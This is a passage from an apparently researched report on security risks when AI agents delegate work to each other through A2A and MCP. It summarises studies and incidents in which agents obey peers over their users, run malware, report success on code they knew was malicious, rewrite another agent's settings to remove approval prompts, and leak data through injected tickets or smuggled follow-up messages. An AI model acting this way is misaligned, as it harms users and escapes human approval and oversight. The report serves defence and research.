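A's credential also identifies only A. DSR Corporation, a software company that proposes adding verifiable credentials to A2A, writes in *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) that agents have no standard way to prove on whose authority they act. B can learn that the support agent sent the request, but not whether a customer, a support manager or nobody wanted the refund.

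### From message to result

In A2A, A's message has three required fields: an identifier, a role, and one or more parts that hold the content. A part can be text, a file, a link or structured data. The role is "user" for any message from the client to the server and "agent" for any message in the other direction. A is the client, so its message reaches B with the role "user" even though no person wrote it. If B's software copies that label into the model's conversation, B's model will treat A's words as a user's.

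A card can state which scopes each skill requires, but a request has no field for the skill A wants, so software that enforces B's policy has no skill name to look up. AGNTCY explains that the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the message's content.

B then either replies directly or opens a task with its own identifier and status. B can also reject the work. A can ask B to cancel the task, but B may already have paid, and the specification does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed. A cancellation request is weaker than a parent's power to stop a child, but the support team can at least try it.

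Tasks can share a context, which groups related exchanges. The specification encourages agents to use this context to make their responses more relevant. That helps when a customer asks a follow-up question, but it also lets a false claim in one request influence a later task whose own text is harmless.

When B finishes, it returns the result as an artifact, such as a document or a confirmation of the refund. B decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the history may not include messages from before the task opened. The specification recommends but does not require audit trails for sensitive operations. A payments team investigating why B paid could therefore find the refund but not the request that led to it.

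AGNTCY also notes that A2A has no standard credential bound to a task. Such a credential is hard to add because B creates the task's identifier only after it receives A's first message, so the credential A sends with that message can't include that identifier. Someone has to issue the task-bound credential later, or bind it to something that already exists, such as the task A was already working on.

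### When a task stops for permission

An A2A agent can pause a task when it needs a credential it doesn't have or a person's approval for a destructive action. It moves the task to a state called TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and normally has to include a message explaining what it needs. Version 0.2.1, which the A2A Project published in 2025, already had this state under the name auth-required, although AGNTCY and Ghumare both present it as new in version 1.0.

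In version 0.2.1 of A2A, the client obtained the credential and passed it to the agent in its next message. Version 1.0 requires the credential to travel outside A2A unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. If credentials passed through a chain of agents, every agent along the way could read them. When the two sides do agree to send credentials through A2A, the specification recommends encrypting sensitive ones and binding each to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it.

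An agent's request for permission can pass back through the agents that delegated the task to the person who assigned the work. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks one agent to find out why an online checkout has become slow and to fix it if that's safe. This agent gives the work to a specialist, which reads logs and concludes that it should restart the payments service. A rule requires approval for restarts, so the specialist pauses its task, and the first agent, as the specialist's client, pauses its own. The engineer then sees the request to restart the payments service alongside the original goal. If the engineer approves, the specialist receives the authority directly and can resume without another message from the first agent.

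Parts of this example are still a proposal. A2A already supports the pause and passing it up the chain, but AGNTCY says that nobody has yet connected these to AGNTCY's approval rules or defined the authorization that comes back. In any form, that authorization can name the restart and the service, but it can't enforce the condition "if that's safe", because the condition is written in ordinary prose and the server that performs the restart has nothing to check it against.

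The specification also doesn't guarantee that a person will decide. A client may fulfill the request itself, or ask another person, agent or service to do so. If an agent in the middle of the chain holds a suitable credential, it could fulfill the request without any human seeing it.

Even when a person decides, it may be the wrong person. The engineer in AGNTCY's example is presumably responsible for the payments service. But suppose a customer was charged twice for an order of EUR 700. B's limit is EUR 500, so it pauses, and the request goes up through A to someone in support, although the payments team decides who may approve large refunds. Requests passed up the chain go to whoever asked for the work. That person can approve access to their own calendar, but is often the wrong person to approve access to the company's money. A2A allows B to contact a human directly, and B's developers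 should probably use that option for refunds.

The pause does not authorize anything. B pauses its own task, so if the pause counted as permission, B could approve its own request by making it. A clause in the working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, rules out treating the pause as permission. It also forbids agents to assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task. If a payments manager approves EUR 700 for one order, a follow-up message asking B to refund the delivery charge too needs separate authorization. The clause leaves the scope, lifetime and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol.

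None of this helps with the original request. B pauses when it lacks something, but it already has everything it needs to make a EUR 400 refund. Claude Code's prompt for messages between sessions has the same gap. To close it, the payments team would have to require approval for actions B can already take.

### Rules that name a tool

AGNTCY's task-based access control can express such a requirement. Administrators attach rules to the agent that makes the calls. The rules name the permitted tools, and a rule can also carry a "Needs Approval" flag. When an agent calls a flagged tool, the system holds the call, notifies a person's registered device and waits briefly.

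Despite the system's name, these rules are standing permissions. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool, so it would look much the same for the legitimate EUR 400 and the fraudulent EUR 480. Unless the company adds the order and the payment record, the person has little to base a decision on.

The other difficulty is that rules of this kind need the name of an operation, and an A2A message doesn't have one. AGNTCY proposes that callers declare the operation they want in the message's metadata, which A2A leaves open for extensions. The declaration would list a skill, the actions and the resources. For the refund request, it might contain the skill "refund", the action "issue refund" and the order number. B could check these against its policy before doing any work. It would then compare the declaration with the work the message seems to call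 for, and refuse or pause if that work goes beyond what was declared.

### Why a declaration may narrow authority but never widen it

A writes the declaration, so B can't treat it as evidence of what A is allowed to do. Let $G(A)$ be the operations that the payments team's policy lets A request, and $D$ the operations that A declares. As before, $P(B)$ is what B may do with its own permissions. For this message, B may do only

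$$D \cap G(A) \cap P(B).$$

This set can never be larger than $G(A) \cap P(B)$, which is what A could have requested without a declaration. If A declares a change of payout account and the policy doesn't let A request one, the declaration gains nothing. If B instead accepted the declaration as permission, the allowed set would become

$$(G(A) \cup D) \cap P(B),$$

and A could obtain anything within B's permissions by naming it. AGNTCY calls this a path to privilege escalation. A2A's guide to extensions likewise tells developers to treat extension data from outsiders as untrusted and forbids extensions that bypass an agent's main security controls.

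The formula resembles the Android rule, which left B unable to do anything for A, but $G(A)$ contains what A may request rather than what A may do alone. The payments team can include refunds of duplicate charges in $G(A)$ even though A has no refund permission, so that the honest customer still gets her money.

A declaration would help most in the payout theft, where the ticket led B to have D change the customer's payout account before B issued a refund. If A had declared only a refund, the account change would fall outside the declaration. The check is more reliable if ordinary code compares the declaration with each tool call and each message to another agent, because a model that judges what a request implies could be misled by the same ticket. B would also have to declare an operation to D, and that operation would have to fall within what A declared to B. AGNTCY's plans for task-bound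 authority include limits that narrow at every step, but it has not built them yet.

The simple fraud would still succeed. The fraudster wants a refund, and A believes her and declares a refund, so the declaration matches the work. More generally, someone who can steer A's model can also steer any declaration the model writes. Ordinary code could write the declaration instead, based on the type of ticket, but only for work whose type is clear before the model reads the details.

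Nobody has registered this extension yet. An official A2A extension needs a recommendation from the protocol's technical steering committee and at least one reference implementation, although the A2A Project has an experimental track for early proposals. AGNTCY expects agents that don't support the extension to ignore the declaration and carry on as they do today. This makes adoption easy, but A might declare a narrow operation to an agent that never enforces it. B can be stricter by listing an extension as required on its card, in which case it must return an error to any client that doesn't declare support for that extension.

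A simpler approach is to use extensions, described by the A2A Project, that make every message follow a fixed data format. The payments team could accept only a form with an order number. This would recreate the narrow operation refund_duplicate_charge within A2A, so it would also be unable to handle unusual complaints.

### In through one protocol and out through another

B would probably make any payment through a tool rather than through A2A. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which defines how tools are described, take inputs and return results. The A2A Project presents the two protocols as complementary and expects an agent to accept a task through A2A and carry it out with MCP tools.

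An MCP request names the tool, so an administrator's rule can apply to it directly. In AGNTCY's example of the slow checkout, every check that works today happens at an MCP server, and nothing is enforced when one agent passes work to the other. But some of what B knew about a request may be lost by the time it reaches the MCP server.

| | At B, through A2A | At the payment tool, through MCP |
|---|---|---|
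| Caller | A | B |
| Operation | Free text, which B's model interprets | A named tool with its inputs |
| Original request | A's message | Missing, unless B passes it on |
| A2A task | B's task identifier | Missing, unless B adds it |

To decide whether A may cause this refund, a check needs the caller from the first column and the operation from the second, but neither point has both. B's A2A server can identify A as the caller, but not which tool B's model will call. The payment tool receives the refund request with B as the caller, and B is allowed to issue the refund.

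A pause can also be misinterpreted when it passes from one protocol to another. A2A has separate states for an agent that needs more information and an agent that needs authorization. An optional MCP extension for long-running tasks has a status called input_required. AGNTCY expects that a single approval could appear as that status on an MCP step and as TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED on the A2A step above it, so B's software would have to translate between them. If the payment tool pauses because it needs a manager's approval and B's software treats this as an ordinary question, B's model might answer it.

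Ghumare reports that developers complain about requests that cross from A2A into MCP, because each layer keeps its own logs. A2A gives every task an identifier, and Ghumare advises developers to attach it to their trace records before they have many agents running. Otherwise, the support team's log shows that agent A sent a message, the payments log shows that agent B issued a refund, and an investigator has to match the two by their times.

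## Do language models obey a peer agent when they would refuse a user?

If neither the framework nor the protocol checks whether A may cause a refund, B's model is the last thing that could stop the payment, by refusing. Models refuse many harmful requests from people, but in 2025 researchers found that several models would carry out such requests when another agent passed them on. Newer models vary a lot. Most of the experiments changed the wording or the setting along with the sender, so it is hard to tell how much the sender alone matters.

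### Eighteen models and three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave agents a tool for running commands on a computer and tried to make them install malware that would let an attacker control the machine. They tried three routes. In the direct route, the user sent the malicious request. In the document route, a user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document with the request hidden inside. In the peer route, one agent retrieved the document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it.

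The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

| Route | Models that ran the malware, first version | Models that ran the malware, current version | Successful attempts, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
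| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

The first version came out in July 2025, and people still cite its figures. For example, the survey *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives its figure of 82.4 percent for the peer route. For the current version, Lupinacci and colleagues dropped one model and added two. They tried six malicious prompts on each model by each route, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted the peer agent in the first version, ran the malware in four of six attempts in the current one.

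The 100 percent therefore means that every model failed at least once with a peer. The last column of the table, totaled from the paper's detailed results, shows a much smaller gap between the peer and the user. Most of that gap comes from models that were cautious with users. Llama 4 refused all six direct requests but ran four of the six that came through a peer, and Claude Opus 4 ran two direct requests and five through a peer. Models that obeyed the user nearly every time had little room to get worse, and a few of them obeyed the peer slightly less often.

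### What changed besides the sender

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. But the user's request contained warning signs, such as strange spelling or pressure to act without asking for confirmation, while the peer agent sent only the command. The receiving agent also had a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which stated that other agents would invoke it.

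The experiment compares a suspicious request from a user with a plain one from a peer. The researchers did not also send the plain request from a user, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sender. Llama 4 might have run the plain command for a user too.

A smaller test with three of the models suggests that the tool can matter more than trust. The researchers replaced the general command tool with one that only checks whether another computer responds. Users and documents could still get the malicious command through by hiding it in the tool's input, but the attack failed every time it came through a peer, because the receiving model kept only the computer's address. When the researchers switched to a tool built on a file search program that can also run other programs, all three models carried out the attack for a peer. A narrow tool therefore helps only if it can't do more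 than intended, and the same is true of an operation like refund_duplicate_charge.

### Groups that do what one agent refuses

A few months earlier, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They ran each framework on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and, where the framework allowed it, on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

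In the main test, the user asks the system to open a web page, and the page leads the system to download a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file must run before anyone can read it. The agent that opened the file reports the error to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. The orchestrator looks for a way around the problem and tells another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

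The web page attack worked in 45 to 64 percent of runs, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. A plain average of the paper's rates for each model is higher, at about 49 to 77 percent. Older prompt injection attacks worked in at most 1 percent of runs. The contrast with direct requests is clearest for GPT-4o, which refused 72 percent of the time when users asked it to run malicious code and never completed the attack, while the web page attack succeeded in 58 to 90 percent of its runs. The Gemini models never refused the direct request, so their results are little evidence of whether working in a group weakens refusals.

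Here too, the request changed along with the sender. The user openly asked for something harmful, whereas the orchestrator asked for help opening a file. Triedman and colleagues consider this a confused deputy problem, because the agent that reads the file turns the attacker's request into what looks like an honest status report.

Their logs also show agents going ahead despite another agent's refusal or warning. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent for browsing files then wrote some itself, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. A's refusal to pass on a suspicious ticket would protect the company only if no other agent picked up the ticket and tried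 again.

### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared attacks through messages between agents with attacks by other routes. They built a system that analyzes financial filings, with an orchestrator and five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They identified 14 attack routes and tried 50 malicious texts on each. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope. The agents' system prompts told them to reject unauthorized requests, but without further defenses, 31.2 percent of attacks succeeded.

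| Defense | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
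| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Tool output, such as a retrieved document, was more dangerous than messages between agents. Lupinacci and colleagues found the reverse when they compared attacks through documents with attacks through peer agents.

Signing had by far the largest effect on messages between agents. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text can't forge a valid signature. But in one of their routes, an attacker has already misled an agent, which then puts the instructions into its own output. Its software would presumably sign that output like any other. A's message to B would also have a genuine signature, even if a fraudster's ticket had prompted it. Each message also carried a record of everyone who had contributed to it. That record may be what helped, but the paper gives a single figure for the two together.

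Limiting tools by role blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It did not reduce the overall rate of attacks through messages, and it would not stop B, because refunds are B's role. The detector flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and sequences that don't fit the workflow, so it would probably pass a refund request from A, since support sends those to B every day. The filters check each message's structure and length and use a small classifier to find text that gives orders rather than information. That works better for documents than for requests, which are supposed to give orders.

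Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2 percent with all four defenses. The rates in the last row of the table average about 3.2 percent over the 14 routes, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The results come from a single system that Paul and Nandy built for the test, and the ranking of the defenses may depend on how they built it. They presented the work at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which were old by then. They reported the highest rate among the three models for each route, so a typical model did better. On the other hand, they used a fixed set of malicious texts, while a real attacker could keep adjusting the text until an attack succeeded. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers beat leading defenses more than 85 percent of the time.

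### Newer models

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models on 49 harmful tasks. Each model first got the task directly. Then a lead agent got the task and could pass work to a subordinate running the same model. The subordinate saw only the lead's instructions.

With delegation, the share of tasks completed in full rose from 30.6 to 77.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14.3 to 63.3 percent for Qwen3-Max. It rose less for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell slightly for Kimi K2.5. It fell from 20.4 to 4.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly because the lead agent refused to start.

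These comparisons have two weaknesses. The lead agent was under pressure, such as a deadline, but the single agent was not. The subordinate was also scored on whether it completed the instruction it received, which may no longer have been harmful. GPT-5's lead agent passed on harmful intent in 2 percent of tasks, yet its subordinate fully completed 36.7 percent. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the lead agents did not remove all the harm, but some of the completed work may have been harmless.

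They addressed part of this by giving the subordinate simulated tools and counting malicious calls. DeepSeek made them in 65.3 percent of tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini in 34.7 percent each, and Claude in none. Claude's lead agent delegated far more often when tools were available, but its subordinate refused in 65.3 percent of tasks, so at least one model often refuses requests from another agent.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) also found large differences between models. Its attack leads a group of web-browsing agents through two malicious sites. The attack succeeded in most runs with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, in half of them with GPT-5.4, and in none with Claude 4.6, which warned about the attack in 92 percent of runs. The researchers did not test subtler versions.

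A strong model may not help much if a weaker one reads the malicious material. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested this with forged files, including on child agents in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It warns companies against assuming that a strong model makes up for a weaker agent, because the agent in charge usually can't see that its helper was fooled. The researchers also repeated the measurement in 3,652 cases and got a different result in 13 percent. With that much variation, the six attempts per model in the study by Lupinacci and colleagues give only a rough rate.

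### Why might a model comply with a peer?

Software often puts a peer's message in the place normally used for a user's. A2A, for example, gives A's message to B the role "user". Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested how much placement matters by putting identical malicious text in a user's message, a tool's description and a tool's output. Among the ten commercial models tested, general-purpose models followed the text much less often when it was in a tool's description than when it was in a user's message. For models built for agent work, the difference was much smaller. The text also had more influence in a tool's description than in the tool's output.

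So placement matters, although Syed and Yasaei did not include messages from peers. But placement alone would lead a model to obey a peer only as much as a user, so it can't explain why Llama 4 refused the user six times and then obeyed the peer.

Training could account for the rest if it rewards models for cooperating with whoever assigns them work. GPT-5 fully completed 22.5 percent of the harmful tasks when working alone, but 61.2 percent as the subordinate of a more permissive lead agent. In *Under the Influence* (2026), malicious advice from an outside adviser swayed current models even though they could tell it from good advice, which suggests they knowingly defer to the adviser. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a lead agent that gave extra trust to helpers from its own model family.

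These studies used finished models, so they don't directly test the effect of training. A direct test would compare two versions of one model, one of them trained without the reward for cooperation. Syed and Yasaei's finding about models built for agent work fits the training explanation, but those models differ from the others in many ways.

A simpler possibility is that the request loses the context that would reveal its purpose. This explanation has the best support of the three. Context is missing, for example, from the bare commands in the peer route and when a lead agent splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

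*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten tasks from AgentDojo to compare the effects of different texts inserted in the same place. In one task, the user asks the agent to refund a friend who paid too much for a dinner, and the researchers edited the note on the friend's payment. AgentDojo's own attack, which is written as if it came from the user and asks for money to be sent to an outside account, had no effect on any model. The researchers also tried a short, ordinary request in the friend's name to send the refund to the friend's sister instead. Across the ten tasks, every model acted most often on plain requests of this kind. The experiment did not use peer agents, but it shows that a request can be more dangerous when nothing about it looks like an attack.

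Acting as an agent may also weaken a model's refusals. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) examines why models acting as agents comply with requests they would refuse as chatbots. It measures signs of refusal in the model's internal state and points to the tool descriptions as the cause. This might explain why agents are generally less cautious than chatbots, but not why the agents studied by Lupinacci and colleagues responded differently to users and peers, because they had the same command tool in both cases.

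These causes are hard to separate in a commercial product. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* includes a control in which agents got matching instructions, but only on the researchers' own test software, because they could not rewrite the instructions that Claude Code and Codex give child agents.

Missing context is the most serious of these problems for B. Installing malware for a stranger is wrong whoever asks, so a careful model can refuse without knowing more. But whether a refund of EUR 480 is proper depends on the payment records and on who authorized it. Without that context, even a model that treated peers and users alike would have no reason to refuse A's request.

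### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The usual scheme, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes prompt injection as a failure of this ranking, in which text from a tool competes with or overrides instructions from a higher source.

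In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well such rankings hold. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions on harmless matters, such as how to name a data field, and varied where each instruction appeared and how they labeled it. The sources were the company running the agent, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note, but did not include a peer agent.

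When a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicted with later messages, the Qwen models usually followed the later messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to give the system prompt priority, usually followed the policy. This does not prove that the training caused the difference, because the two families differ in other ways too. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to write a file, every model, including gpt-oss, followed the policy less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in a labeled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

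The models also rarely mentioned a conflict. By a keyword count, at most 2.9 percent of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the disagreement. If A's request contradicted B's policy, the payments team would probably see no sign of it in B's reply.

Peer agents have no obvious place in the ranking of instruction sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes a small set of role labels, while agents receive instructions from many kinds of source. A prompt can add levels by stating each instruction's priority, but Laddha and colleagues found that none of the models they tested reliably followed even two stated levels. Labeling messages that come from agents doesn't solve the problem on its own either. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), such labels alone did not stop malicious text from copying itself from agent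 to agent.

Any fixed rank for A's messages leads B to mishandle some refund requests. If the messages rank with tool output, B should treat them as information and never act on them, so it would not issue even the honest refund. If they rank with a user's messages, B will issue the fraudulent refund too, because a ranking only settles conflicts and A's request doesn't conflict with B's instructions. The payments team could create a conflict by adding a rule to B's system prompt, such as requiring B to find a duplicate charge in the payment records before it pays. Whether B follows that rule when A says the charge is already confirmed would then depend on the model.

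## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Between September 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four attacks in which one agent's output became another agent's instructions or settings. Three targeted software already in use: the automation on one of Google's open-source projects, ServiceNow's business software, and coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The other used the A2A protocol, but the researchers built both agents themselves.

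### A comment from a trusted account

Google develops its Agent Development Kit for Python in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can open an issue there to report a problem or a pull request to propose a code change. The project's maintainers decide which changes to merge.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes two kinds of agents that worked on this repository. A triage agent read pull requests from anyone and had three tools, which let it view, label and comment on a pull request. Other agents, which ran on Google's Gemini models, could review code or carry out a written instruction. They had permission to change issues and pull requests across the repository, so they started only when someone with a trusted role in the project addressed them in a comment.

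The software controlled who could start a restricted agent by checking which account had posted the comment requesting it. Google's team had the triage agent post from an ordinary user account, adk-bot, instead of one that GitHub marks as a bot. The account was also a collaborator, a role that the check accepted. An outsider could therefore put an instruction in a pull request, and the triage agent would post a comment that started a restricted agent. The check worked as designed, because the comment did come from a collaborator's account, but it did not establish whether any human collaborator wanted the work done.

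The triage agent had no tool listed for starting other agents, but it could start them by posting a comment, because this repository treated comments from certain accounts, including the agent's, as commands. Anyone who looked only at the agent's tools to determine what it could do would have missed this.

Lisichkin tested the idea on a separate project with the same kind of automation, not on Google's repository, and used a personal account in place of adk-bot. The triage model ignored the first attempts because its instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once the request read like an ordinary triage step, and the comment then started the restricted agent.

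Some of the evidence came from the real repository. Another researcher had already got its triage agent to post a harmless marker, and a restricted agent had approved code changes after a real collaborator asked it for a review. Both ends of the path therefore worked on the live project, but Lisichkin does not report that anyone ran the whole path there.

The restricted agent also had more power than its designers seem to have intended. They connected it to a GitHub tool server but left out the setting that limits its other tools, so it could run shell commands and read the job's access token. The token did not permit code changes, but anyone holding it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker proposes a change that contains malicious code, then uses the token to forge a review record in which a project member asks for an automated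 check and the change passes it.

A maintainer would still have to merge the change. Google declined to pay a reward for this reason, since its program excludes attacks that depend on deceiving someone, but it credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository. Requiring a maintainer to merge changes is a real safeguard, although a forged review targets that maintainer.

### A more serious path through the same account

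Over the weekend after Lisichkin found this path, the project added two more agents. One analyzed issues and pull requests from outside users and commented on some of them. The other wrote a fix for an issue and opened a pull request, but only after a trusted project member requested the fix in a comment. The analysis agent also posted as adk-bot, so its comment counted as a request from a trusted member.

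More was at stake here because the machine running the fixing agent stored adk-bot's access token, a Google API key and a key for a Google Cloud account. The agent's software allowed it to run only two programs, both for working with the repository. But one of them can start other programs, and nothing checked the files the agent wrote. Both programs also used adk-bot's token, so injected text could misuse the token through the allowed programs alone. According to Lisichkin, someone with no role in the project could have run code on the machine and copied all three credentials just by opening an issue.

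A video from Lisichkin shows the full chain, from an issue to the theft of an access token. The token was presumably a stand-in, because Lisichkin could not establish what Google's own token allowed. It may have covered only public repositories, and no public evidence shows that it could push code straight to the main branch. (An entry for July 2 in the report's timeline nonetheless calls the token "broadly scoped.")

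Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. It rated the impact as reduced because code goes through an internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. The project had removed the affected automation by July 2, and Google confirmed the fix on July 21. When Pillar published the report on August 3, Google had not decided whether to pay a reward for this second finding.

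Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own identities, with narrow permissions, instead of tying them to user accounts. If adk-bot had not been a collaborator, the existing check would probably have stopped both paths. The report also advises against letting any agent start a more privileged one without a control that injected text cannot forge. A maintainer's approval on a separate page would qualify, but a comment would not, because an agent can write one.

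### A helper found through discovery

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist product has a feature called agent discovery, which lets AI agents pass tasks to one another even if no developer has placed them in the same workflow. In late 2025, AppOmni, a company that secures business software, showed that a malicious ticket could exploit this feature.

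ServiceNow's default settings met all three conditions for agents to discover each other: the language model supported discovery, the agents were on the same team, and each agent was marked "discoverable". Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel joined one team automatically, often without anyone noticing. When an agent couldn't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for one that could. In the reach calculation, deploying an agent to a channel added arrows between it and every other agent there.

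AppOmni's main test used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, in a channel that only an administrator could use. The first agent summarized incident tickets, and the second could read, create and update many kinds of records. The attacker, a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, wrote a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator later asked the first agent to work on that ticket, the second agent joined the task and copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

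By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, even if someone else wrote the text they read. The software therefore checked the administrator's permissions. An administrator may read the confidential ticket and edit the attacker's, so the software allowed both steps.

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which is slightly misleading. In the main test, both agents had the administrator's privileges and differed only in their tools. The low-privileged party was the person who wrote the ticket. This affects which remedies would work:

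- If each agent may do only what its user may do, the theft succeeds, because the user is an administrator.
- If a recruited agent may use only the tools of the agent that recruited it, as in the Android rule, the theft fails. But discovery also becomes pointless, because its purpose is to find tools that the first agent lacks.
- If the agents may do only what the author of the instruction may do, the theft fails, because that author couldn't read the confidential ticket. The software would have to know who wrote each piece of text that the agents read.

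In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. It used its own agents and accounts, and does not report an attack on a ServiceNow customer. The attacks worked only when the agents' tools ran without supervision.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team replied that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation for clarity. Aaron Costello, who did the research, told The Hacker News (2025) that he found the discovery alarming because it wasn't a bug. A company using Now Assist therefore had to change its own settings rather than wait for a patch.

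AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email. In this case, the request would go to the administrator, who would see an edit they never asked for. AppOmni also suggests splitting agents into small teams that each handle one task. This removes most of the links between agents, although an attacker can still misuse whatever the agents on one team can do. Finally, AppOmni recommends monitoring, and in November 2025 it launched a product that monitors ServiceNow agents (AppOmni, 2025). The company therefore had a commercial interest in the problem, but it reports that ServiceNow did not dispute how the feature works.

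### Settings files in a shared folder

Many coding agents keep their settings in files inside the project they are working on. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that Copilot could edit a project's settings file to turn off the prompts that ask the user to approve its actions. Developers of coding agents responded by restricting agents' changes to their own settings.

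In September 2025, Rehberger pointed out that blocking an agent from loosening its own restrictions is not enough when a second agent runs on the same computer. Even if Copilot could no longer loosen its own restrictions, it could still loosen Claude Code's, and Claude Code could loosen Copilot's. Rehberger named this cross-agent privilege escalation (summarized in Willison, 2025).

*Cross-Agent Attack* (maximalfocus, 2025) describes a handoff that has no addressee and contains no request. The compromised agent writes a settings file for the other agent, which loads it as part of its normal startup the next time the user starts it. In the refund example, A asked B to use permissions B already had. Here, the attack widens what the second agent can do without asking anyone, and that agent can then widen what the first can do.

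Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found the same gap in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex before learning of Rehberger's work. Each agent generally would not or could not weaken its own settings, but would rewrite the other's. Coding agents routinely write files in a project, and another agent's settings look like any other project file.

In Kaplan's tests, both the models' own caution and Codex's sandbox failed. Both agents usually recognized the attack when they could see the whole plan, but each cooperated when it saw only the part that concerned the other agent. The sandbox, which restricts the files and programs an agent can reach, made Codex's own settings read-only but left most of the project writable, including Claude Code's settings.

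Neither Rehberger nor Kaplan describes a victim. An attacker would need a user who runs two agents on the same project, and would have to get malicious text past the first agent and then wait for the user to start the second. However, Willison and Kaplan both describe using more than one agent as normal. The products also change quickly. Kaplan found that a version of Codex only two minor releases old would still rewrite its own settings, and reported this to OpenAI. But six months after Rehberger described the gap between agents, it was still open in a different pair of products.

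For both Claude Code and Codex, an administrator can move security settings out of the project to a place where project files cannot override them. Kaplan warns that this protection is off by default and that the administrator has to configure it separately for each agent. Willison planned to run coding agents in a locked-down container, isolated from the rest of the computer. That would limit the damage, but two agents in one container could still change each other's settings.

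### Extra instructions in the middle of a task

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published an attack that comes from the agent receiving the work. The group built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that was supposed to supply market news. The two agents communicated through A2A.

The user asks the financial assistant for their portfolio and then for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passes the briefing request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant sends a series of questions that look like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answers them and reveals its instructions, a description of its tools and its entire conversation with the user. The log has 17 entries between the briefing request and the final answer, all from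 this unwanted exchange.

In a second demonstration, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user still received the news summary. Unit 42's test software displayed every step, but an ordinary chat window would probably show only the summary. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling.

The financial assistant used its own permission to buy shares, and the messages came from the agent it had chosen to contact. No check compared the later messages with what the user wanted. The Android rule has the same gap because it doesn't cover replies. Refusing all such messages isn't a good solution, because an agent that receives an unclear request should be able to ask what it means.

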